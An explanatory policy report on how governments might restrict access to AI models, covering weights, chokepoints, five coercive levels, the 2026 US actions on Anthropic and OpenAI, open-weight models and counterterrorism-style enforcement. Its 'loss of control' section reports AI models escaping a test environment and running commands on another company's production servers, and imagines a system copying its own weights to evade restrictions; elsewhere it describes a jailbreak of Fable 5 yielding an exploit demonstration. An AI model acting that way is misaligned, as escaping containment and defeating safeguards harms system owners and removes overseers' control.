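# Restricting access to AI models by force of law: how far governments might have to go, what it would cost, and what follows if they fail

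## AI models and the points where access to them can be cut off

An access restriction on artificial intelligence is any rule or pressure a government uses to limit who may obtain, host or use an AI model. Until 2026, the United States restricted hardware instead, by controlling exports of advanced chips. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed the developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, this was the first time the country had applied export controls to a model rather than to the chips used to train it.

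An order like that works as long as someone within the government's reach can switch the model off. People disagree about what governments would have to do once nobody within their reach can. Some expect restrictions to become as coercive as counterterrorism, with surveillance, criminal penalties for possession, and pressure or force abroad. Others think such measures are unnecessary, unworkable, or worse than the harm they are meant to prevent. Much of the disagreement depends on a few technical facts about what a model is, how many chips it needs, and who holds the copies.

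### Weights, training and running

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, and so determine what the model produces for any given input. During training, software shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

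Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips than training one. Anyone with a copy of the weights can load them into the memory of enough chips and start sending requests. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of "only a few."

The largest models now in circulation need more than a few chips to run. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), by the cloud company Hyperstack, describes running it on 32 rented Nvidia H100 chips for $64 an hour. That is about $1,500 a day, which a small firm or a well-funded criminal group could afford. Moonshot itself recommends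 64 chips or more, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide by another cloud company, Spheron.

To stop a large training run, a government has to find a building full of chips that uses a lot of electricity. Stopping people from running an existing model means finding a few dozen chips, or a single desktop computer if the model is small. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability also falls from year to year, so even training runs become harder to find.

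### What a government can still do after release

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through servers run by the developer or a partner. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Some developers of closed models offer only an app, while others let customers adapt the model through a programming interface, but the important question for a government is whether anyone other than the developer and its partners has the weights.

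Every request to a closed model passes through a machine that an identifiable company controls, so a government can make that company filter requests, keep logs, turn away certain customers, fix a fault for all users at once, or suspend the service. The June directive showed how blunt and how effective such an order can be. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

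A government can end the public's access to a closed model without being sure that no copy survives. Training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, and Barnett regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. Theft of the weights could also turn a closed model into something like an open one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it expresses doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

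Developers have almost none of these controls over an open-weight model. They cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Anyone can easily disable external safeguards such as content filters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning) can remove the refusals that the developer built into the model. Developers cannot log use, because the model runs on machines that users own or rent. Updates reach only those who choose to install them. Licence terms also do little, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which gives the example of Meta. Its licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but they were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

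The same properties make open-weight models useful to many people with no bad intentions. A hospital can use one while keeping patient data on its own computers, a university can study the model's inner workings, and speakers of a minority language can adapt one to their language at low cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Any rule strict enough to stop the few people who misuse open-weight models will also restrict these other users.

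### From chip factory to user

A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers or operators that a government can control it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why the best chokepoints involve hardware. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect. Regulators can count the chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and very few companies make them. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties, because copying them costs almost nothing.

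Chip production is the narrowest point. In *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, Scharre (2024) noted that the chips for the most advanced models came only from Taiwan and relied on technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. A government with authority over such firms can forbid sales to certain countries, demand a record of every buyer, or require chips that report their location. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) estimate that there are dozens of highly advanced chip factories, and think that rival states could easily verify a halt to new production. However, controls on new chips do not restrict the use of chips already sold.

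Most of those chips are in data centres, and relatively few large data centres hold the great majority of the chips' total computing performance. A government can order the operators to register, admit inspectors, identify their customers, report large training runs and cut off customers who break the rules. Barnett expects this stage to become harder to police. Smuggled chips leave no formal record, the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and few states would open their military data centres to inspection.

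There is also disagreement about how small a computing system such control should cover. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing, to guard against the risks that control poses to privacy and other values. Barnett argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to gather and monitor even the small clusters capable of running it. A government could accept both points, and would then have to choose between putting those values at risk and leaving clusters that could run the model unmonitored.

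Developers are the next point where access can be cut off. Few companies work near the frontier; a rough indication is that 12 published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. A government can require developers to report what their models can do, give outside evaluators access, guard the weights against theft, limit use to approved users, or not publish the weights. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to limiting open release. The developer is the last point at which one order can cover every copy of a model. But the order only binds developers under the government's jurisdiction, and several leading open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, are Chinese. Webster (2026) judges in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

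After a model is published, some hosts store its files for download and others rent out the chips that run it. The largest storage platform, Hugging Face, is a single company that can search its whole collection. Linford (2026), in *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside*, reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public repositories there found five models with hidden malware, which the platform disabled. Users had already downloaded the five models 2,428 times, and a takedown does not remove downloaded copies. The US government has considered stricter controls on hosting. Lawfare describes reports of a possible executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, as well as a letter opposing broad restrictions from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations. Takedowns would probably deter casual users,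 but someone determined can look for a copy on a foreign server or get one from an acquaintance.

Users are at the end of the chain, and nobody has a list of them. A government could order them not to keep or run a certain model, but enforcing the order would require finding out what is on private machines. Barnett and colleagues give the monitoring of consumer hardware their lowest grade for technological readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes exist. They hope consumer computers could stay exempt, except where advanced models have already spread or dangerous work has come to need very little computing. They also warn that regulating dangerous AI after deployment would take much more invasive measures than regulating it beforehand, and might not be possible.

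### Five coercive levels

Governments can put different amounts of force behind a restriction. The table divides them into five levels.

| Coercive level | Whom it addresses | What penalty backs it | What the state must know about private conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A few developers | None in law; the prospect of an order, or of lost goodwill and contracts | Only what the developer volunteers |
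| Order | A named developer, host or chip seller | Fines, loss of export rights, prosecution of the firm | Whether the firm has complied |
| Licence | Every firm that trains, publishes, hosts or exports models of a certain kind | Refusal or withdrawal of the licence; fines or prosecution for acting without one | What each firm's models can do, and who its customers are |
| Penalties for possession or use | Anyone who holds or runs a forbidden model, private individuals included | Fines, seizure of equipment, prison | What files people keep and what they run on their own or rented machines |
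| Counterterrorism-level enforcement | Anyone who might obtain or misuse a model, their helpers, and foreign firms and states | Long prison terms, frozen assets, sanctions, sabotage or force abroad | What people say, buy and plan before they act |

The US government used the first three levels in 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners. The government also issued the June order to Anthropic, and by October it had an unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) treats as de facto licensing. The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. The June order was formally a licence requirement for exports, and it became an order to shut down only because Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users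 from American ones.

The lower three levels, up to and including licences, apply to companies, which a ministry can list, write to and fine, but penalties for possession apply to individuals, most of whom the state has no other reason to watch. In the United States, these penalties might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing regime include free-speech protections either way. A ban on having the weights would presumably face a harder test than a requirement for a licence to publish them.

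Escalation means moving to a higher level because the lower one no longer works. How far a government has to escalate depends a good deal on where along the chain it acts. A request may be enough if the developer still has the only copy of the model. Once users have copies, none of the three lower levels is directed at them.

### Three meanings of "loss of control"

Writers on AI use "loss of control" to mean at least three different things, and arguments about restrictions go wrong when they switch from one meaning to another.

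Loss of control over the technology means that a government can no longer stop people from obtaining or running a model. Barnett discusses a closely related loss, that of the option to restrain AI development, and classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Loss of governing capacity is a much larger failure, in which a government can no longer keep order, protect its people or enforce its laws. A state can suffer the smaller loss and still function. For example, no government can stop people from copying films, but courts, taxes and police continue as before. Whether the same would be true of AI models depends on how much damage someone can do with one.

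The phrase "loss of control" is most common in AI safety research, where it refers to people losing control of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Others use the phrase more loosely. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's production servers (Truth on the Market, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). In November California sued the company over what *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) counts as 80 "loss-of-control incidents", including the Hugging Face breach. These were serious failures of containment, but they do not seem to meet the stricter definition.

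Access restrictions are supposed to prevent loss of control over the technology and loss of governing capacity. Runaway AI systems are one possible cause of both. A system that could copy its own weights to new servers and find its own computing power would defeat a restriction, and the police would have no human user to arrest. Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND of the countermeasures that might then remain, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett doubts that even these would be sure to work.

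### The dilemma

If a government relies only on requests, orders and licences to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, the restriction may hold only until a comparable model appears with open weights. An essay in Just Security observes that models spread in ways far harder to contain than physical supply chains. If the government goes further, it may do more harm than the model would have done. Analysts at Brookings argue that even a ban on Chinese open-weight models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Searching private computers would also reduce people's liberty, a harm that neither objection covers. Barnett and colleagues, who support strong controls, concede part of this. They describe their own proposals as a significant expansion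 of governmental authority, but argue that overseeing a few key inputs now could spare people a more intrusive government later.

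## Restrictions on developers, from requests to licences

In 2026 US officials tried the first three coercive levels, mainly on two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The record covers only a few months and much of it is secret, but it is the best evidence available of how much a government can get developers to do without passing a law, and of which models it cannot restrict that way.

### Requests

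At the lowest level, officials ask a developer to delay a model or limit who may use it, and the developer has no legal duty to agree. The limited release that began the year's dispute did not involve even a request. In April, Anthropic itself chose to give its Mythos model only to a select group of companies and agencies, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems and browsers, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The company called this scheme Project Glasswing.

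Some later accounts confuse Mythos 5, which the government restricted in June, with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The law firm HSF Kramer, for example, dates Mythos 5 to April. The April model was Claude Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June.

Mythos Preview was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to make officials reconsider their role. By early May the White House was weighing a formal review of new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them.

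OpenAI received the clearest request. It had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave a small group of partners a preview, told the government who they were, and said publicly that officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so the request delayed it by at least 12 days. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, collected these statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

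OpenAI agreed to the delay two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and this very likely influenced its decision. Before the delay, observers could think that the administration had singled out a company it disliked. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the GPT-5.6 episode as evidence that officials were applying a policy to the whole industry.

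In July the administration began to influence which customers a developer could serve. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had picked the early users of their strongest models themselves, through similar programmes called Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now dictating which companies could have access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which it works with companies to find and fix software flaws. According to one anonymous source, the clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of approving who can use new models.

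A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that all testing and meetings are voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Both accounts could be true. A company can keep the formal decision and still clear its list of partners with officials because it worries about what might happen if it doesn't.

The latest reported request concerned research rather than customers. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story from early December. The story reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop work on cryptography. Any later research was to stay with a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026)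 adds that the two developers, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the agency of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

It is unclear whether the companies stopped. VandeHei could not establish that all of them did, and on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced tighter limits on access to the findings, but no pause. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December. Officials can make a request within hours and without a statute. But there is no document that a court or a newspaper could examine, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the government asked for or whether anyone complied.

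### The order of 12 June

An order is a binding instruction to a named company, backed by penalties. Anthropic received one on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

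Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, but Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

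According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, which helps explain why it shut out all its customers and not only the foreign ones. Its older models kept running. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, it could presumably obey a similar order by shutting out only foreigners.

Commerce used an unusual legal basis, an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weak points in this. One is that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

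The other problem is whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is "deemed" to have exported it to that person's home country. But someone who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights or the code. Commerce itself has previously held that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

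The government's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. If foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by questioning it at scale, access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that computers run. Engineers can do this with a lot of work, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version as a deemed export. On this reading, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners living in the United States. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, made a related argument in a lawsuit on 23 June.

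The law applies more clearly to the weights themselves, since handing them over probably counts as a release of technology. However, the rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation, which presumably includes a model that anyone can download. If so, the power that Commerce used against a closed model would be of little use against an open-weight one.

Anthropic and the government also disagreed about the danger of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak that exposed only routine defensive work. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.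 In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that recalling models over findings like this would stop almost all new releases by leading developers.

The administration's version has come out mostly through the press. In Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials maintain that Lutnick acted because Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had not responded seriously, so the complaint was partly about how the company behaved.

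Anthropic ran the comparison between models itself and had an interest in the result, but the government has not published anything to contradict it. If the comparison is right, an attacker could have used another model the same day to get most of what the order blocked. An official could still have worried that a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards also powers Mythos 5. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

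On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had first asked Anthropic for a voluntary pause, and what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

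According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Even so, the government got much more than it had demanded in the letter of 12 June, which only required Anthropic to apply for licences.

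HSF Kramer concludes that companies in this position may do better to negotiate than to sue. That is sensible advice for a company losing customers every day. It also means the government can gain a good deal from an order that a court might later find unlawful.

### Licensing without a licensing law

A licensing regime is a standing rule that every company must get permission before doing a certain thing. Officially, the United States has no such rule for AI models. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under one clause, the order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model.

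The order does create a voluntary review. Agencies had 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and choose those partners together with the government. According to Chatham House, the review period was reportedly 90 days before industry lobbied against it.

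Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and the agencies then finished it by the deadline, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House has not published it. Officials showed it to invited companies on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so those companies are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

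*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) gives the main points as described by people who attended. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who has had access. Officials from several agencies review the model, and encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release.

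Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Other developers do not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are, and Semafor reports a worry that they may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. In *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

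Conner argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing, though he concedes that no single one does. Officials now set the standard a model must meet and decide who gets it early and when the public may have it. Every other developer can see from the treatment of Anthropic what might happen to them if they refuse. Congress has not explicitly authorised any of these steps.

Conner also worries that, under secret rules, a president could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, without anyone outside knowing. When Conner wrote about the framework again in October, it was still unclear which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. His think tank is on the left, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, uses the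 label too. He told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The administration can answer that no rule forbids a developer to release a model without review, which seems legally correct, at least until Commerce sends the developer a letter. That answer looks weaker in practice because VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He does not name the models or his sources, so the claim needs some caution. If the report is accurate, developers are seeking permission that officials sometimes refuse, and it is fair to call that "licensing".

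The arrangement lacks much of what usually comes with a licence, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Several of its critics would accept a stronger power if it came with safeguards like these. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for public criteria, which Congress would then write into law. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, objects to the burden itself, and warned in July that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules".

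### Proposals to restrict open-weight models

The August framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly states that it does not restrict them after release. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might include such models later, according to Mitchell. Even then, the framework would not suit the most capable open-weight models, because it relies on developers to volunteer and many of those models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models like Moonshot's Kimi K3.

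US officials have considered several other tools:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to their models without a licence.
- The possible executive order on liability for hosting Chinese models could also make American hosts guarantee the models' security.
- The NSA and the White House cyber office could publish an advisory discouraging their use.
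- The Treasury could sanction Chinese developers found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested in July.

By mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November the administration was discussing a much milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. In a Reuters report, carried by ChinaTechNews as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), three people familiar with the plan described it as a way to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, and a US government website had used an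 Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

China could restrict its own developers far more directly, because they are within its jurisdiction. Webster found that it has not decided how far to go. Moonshot was able to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max the same month, but it may have had commercial reasons.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert opposes restrictions on open models but expected them soon. In July, Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that the most likely step was for the US government to ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected this within six months, by about 12 January 2027. He reasoned that an open-weight model would soon match Mythos, that the government's new testing programme would flag it,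 and that officials would find it hard to give up habits formed in fear.

The models arrived even sooner than Lambert's argument required. Five days after his article, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which according to CNBC had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights on 4 November. The company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data, but the model still scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor, The Next Web reported. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, and Amazon released Ergo, an American open-weight model, on 1 December.

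No ban has followed. According to the November Reuters report, US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. Lambert's forecast has about five weeks left, and a single executive order could still prove him right, but it looks likely to fail. He seems to have misjudged how the government would respond, although he was apparently right about the technology.

One reason may be that a ban would have hurt American companies that already rely on these models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Lambert had also suggested that pressure for a ban would ease if an American company released an open model as capable as the Chinese ones. Ergo only partly meets that condition, since it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on two coding tests, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI.

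### Dependence on a few companies

US officials secured compliance in June and July because the companies had offices, customers and government relationships to lose. Anthropic held the weights of Fable 5 and chose to obey the order. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 on schedule but waited. A person familiar with the framework told Axios that it relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

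Moonshot, a company outside this group, unveiled Kimi K3 within three weeks of Fable 5's return. Lambert argues that if the United States bans an open-weight model and China does not, law-abiding American users will lose access to it, but anyone with bad intentions will still be able to get it easily. He thinks that only a global agreement could set a ceiling on open models, and that governments are not close to reaching one.

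## What enforcement on the scale of counterterrorism would involve

To stop a private person who has downloaded Kimi K3 and rents chips to run it, a government needs a rule that applies to individuals and a way to find out who has the file. Requests, orders and licences do not stop such a person.

The fourth coercive level penalizes possession or use, but the police still act mostly on what they happen to find or what others report. Enforcement on the scale of counterterrorism adds an ongoing effort to find people before they do harm.

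Some prominent advocates of tough rules use comparisons other than counterterrorism. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) likens a ban on dangerous open-weight models to bans on guns and child pornography. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, liken their proposed prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Counterterrorism is more useful as a yardstick than as a description of anyone's plan. It is probably the most intrusive system that democracies run against private individuals in peacetime, and the law defines many of its parts precisely.

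### The parts of counterterrorism enforcement

Most criminal law punishes people for harm they have done or tried to do, but terrorism law can apply before anyone attempts an attack. In the United States, section 2339A of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to give "material support" knowing or intending that it will help someone prepare or commit certain violent crimes. Section 2339B covers support for a foreign terrorist organisation. Under that section, prosecutors must show that the giver knew the government had designated the group or knew that it engaged in terrorism, but they do not have to connect the support to any attack.

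The maximum sentence is normally 15 years under Section 2339A and 20 years under Section 2339B. Support can be any service or any property, "tangible or intangible", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support*. In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 2339B from people who wanted to teach designated groups how to settle disputes peacefully.

British law has a general offence of preparing terrorist acts, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* also makes it a crime to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, or to view it online, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Prosecutors need not prove that the holder was planning anything. The holder can offer a reasonable excuse, such as journalism, academic research, or having had no reason to believe that the document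 contained such information.

The other parts are ways of finding people. Governments keep watchlists of known and suspected terrorists and check travellers against them. Banks must report suspicious transactions. Intelligence agencies and police intercept messages, usually under a warrant or court supervision. Informants join groups and report what they hear. In a sting, an undercover officer poses as a supplier or accomplice, and prosecutors charge the suspect with attempting an attack that could never have worked.

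Each of these methods makes the others more useful. A bank's report may identify a suspect, which gives the police grounds for a warrant, and they may learn from the suspect's messages where to send an informant. These methods work because terrorists have to talk to each other, move money and buy things. Someone who runs a downloaded model alone may do none of these things, and the police can infer little from possession of a model about how someone intends to use it.

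### Counterparts for AI models

The table shows what each part could become if a government applied it to AI models, and how much of it already existed in December 2026.

| Part of counterterrorism | Counterpart for AI models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Material support | Giving a terrorist group a model, or help with running one | Existing law probably covers it |
| Preparation | Obtaining a model in order to carry out an attack | Existing law covers it if prosecutors can prove the purpose |
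| Possession of useful material | Keeping or sharing listed weights | Enacted in the UK for models made to produce child sexual abuse images; only imaginable for general-purpose models |
| Watchlists | Names that cloud firms and chip sellers must refuse | Exists for sanctioned people and companies; only imaginable for ordinary users |
| Financial reporting | Cloud firms and chip sellers reporting their customers | Proposed for US cloud firms in 2024, never in force |
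| Surveillance and searches | Monitoring downloads and scanning devices for listed weights | Only imaginable for weights; British border officers scan for known abuse images |
| Informants and stings | Undercover officers offering or seeking banned weights | Only imaginable as a standing programme |

The first row needs no new law because a file of weights is presumably intangible property. Someone who knowingly sent a model to a designated group could face 20 years in prison even if no government had restricted the model. But prosecutors would struggle to show that a developer who published weights for everyone had knowingly given them to the group.

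### Possession as a crime

Britain has already passed a law making it a crime to possess a narrow class of AI models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* forbids people to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term covers programs, services and "information in electronic form" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, so it includes files of model weights made for that purpose. The maximum sentence is five years. The section did not come into force when the Act became law and needs a separate start date.

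The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the adapted models. The law already banned abuse imagery but not these models. The factsheet adds that the new offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it covers only models optimised to produce such imagery.

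That approach would not work for a general-purpose model such as Kimi K3. Nobody made it for attacks, and most people who run it want help with code or documents. Section 58 would also be hard to apply. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the section does not cover everyday information, such as maps and timetables, merely because a terrorist could use it. A general-purpose model seems closer to a map than to a bomb manual, although a version trained further on attack techniques might be closer to the manual.

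A legislature that wanted to ban a general-purpose model would therefore have to name it on a list or set a capability threshold. A list is clearer, and the police could identify each file by its hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and so does compressing the model, which users routinely do to save memory. The law could cover every version derived from a listed model, but investigators would then have to compare the weights, which takes longer and requires access to the whole file. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) opposes a ban but describes modified versions as "difficult to trace or reverse".

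A threshold would cover modified versions and models that nobody has listed yet, but a private person cannot easily tell whether a model exceeds it. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would let a new federal department define "advanced" AI and adjust the definition as the technology improves. A large developer could keep up with the changes. But if a possession offence used a definition that changes this way, a hobbyist might become a criminal without doing anything new.

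The bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty" for companies. The summary by Sanders and Casar does not mention possession, but a court might still count running a downloaded model as deploying it. The proposed agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If someone had already published the weights, the agency would have to find the copies first.

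### Duties on hosts, cloud firms and chip sellers

Companies between the developer and the user could do much of the detection. British rules already require certain platforms to register with the National Crime Agency and report the child sexual abuse content they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*. The new offence for image-generators exempts an internet company that merely carries such a file. It also exempts a company that stores one for a user, if the company did not know what the file was and promptly removes it after finding out.

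A government could apply these rules to listed weights almost word for word. Hugging Face could check each upload against a list of hashes, as it already checks for malware. A requirement to report everyone who had downloaded a model before it was listed would be far more intrusive, and would give the police something like a watchlist of people who had broken no law when they downloaded it.

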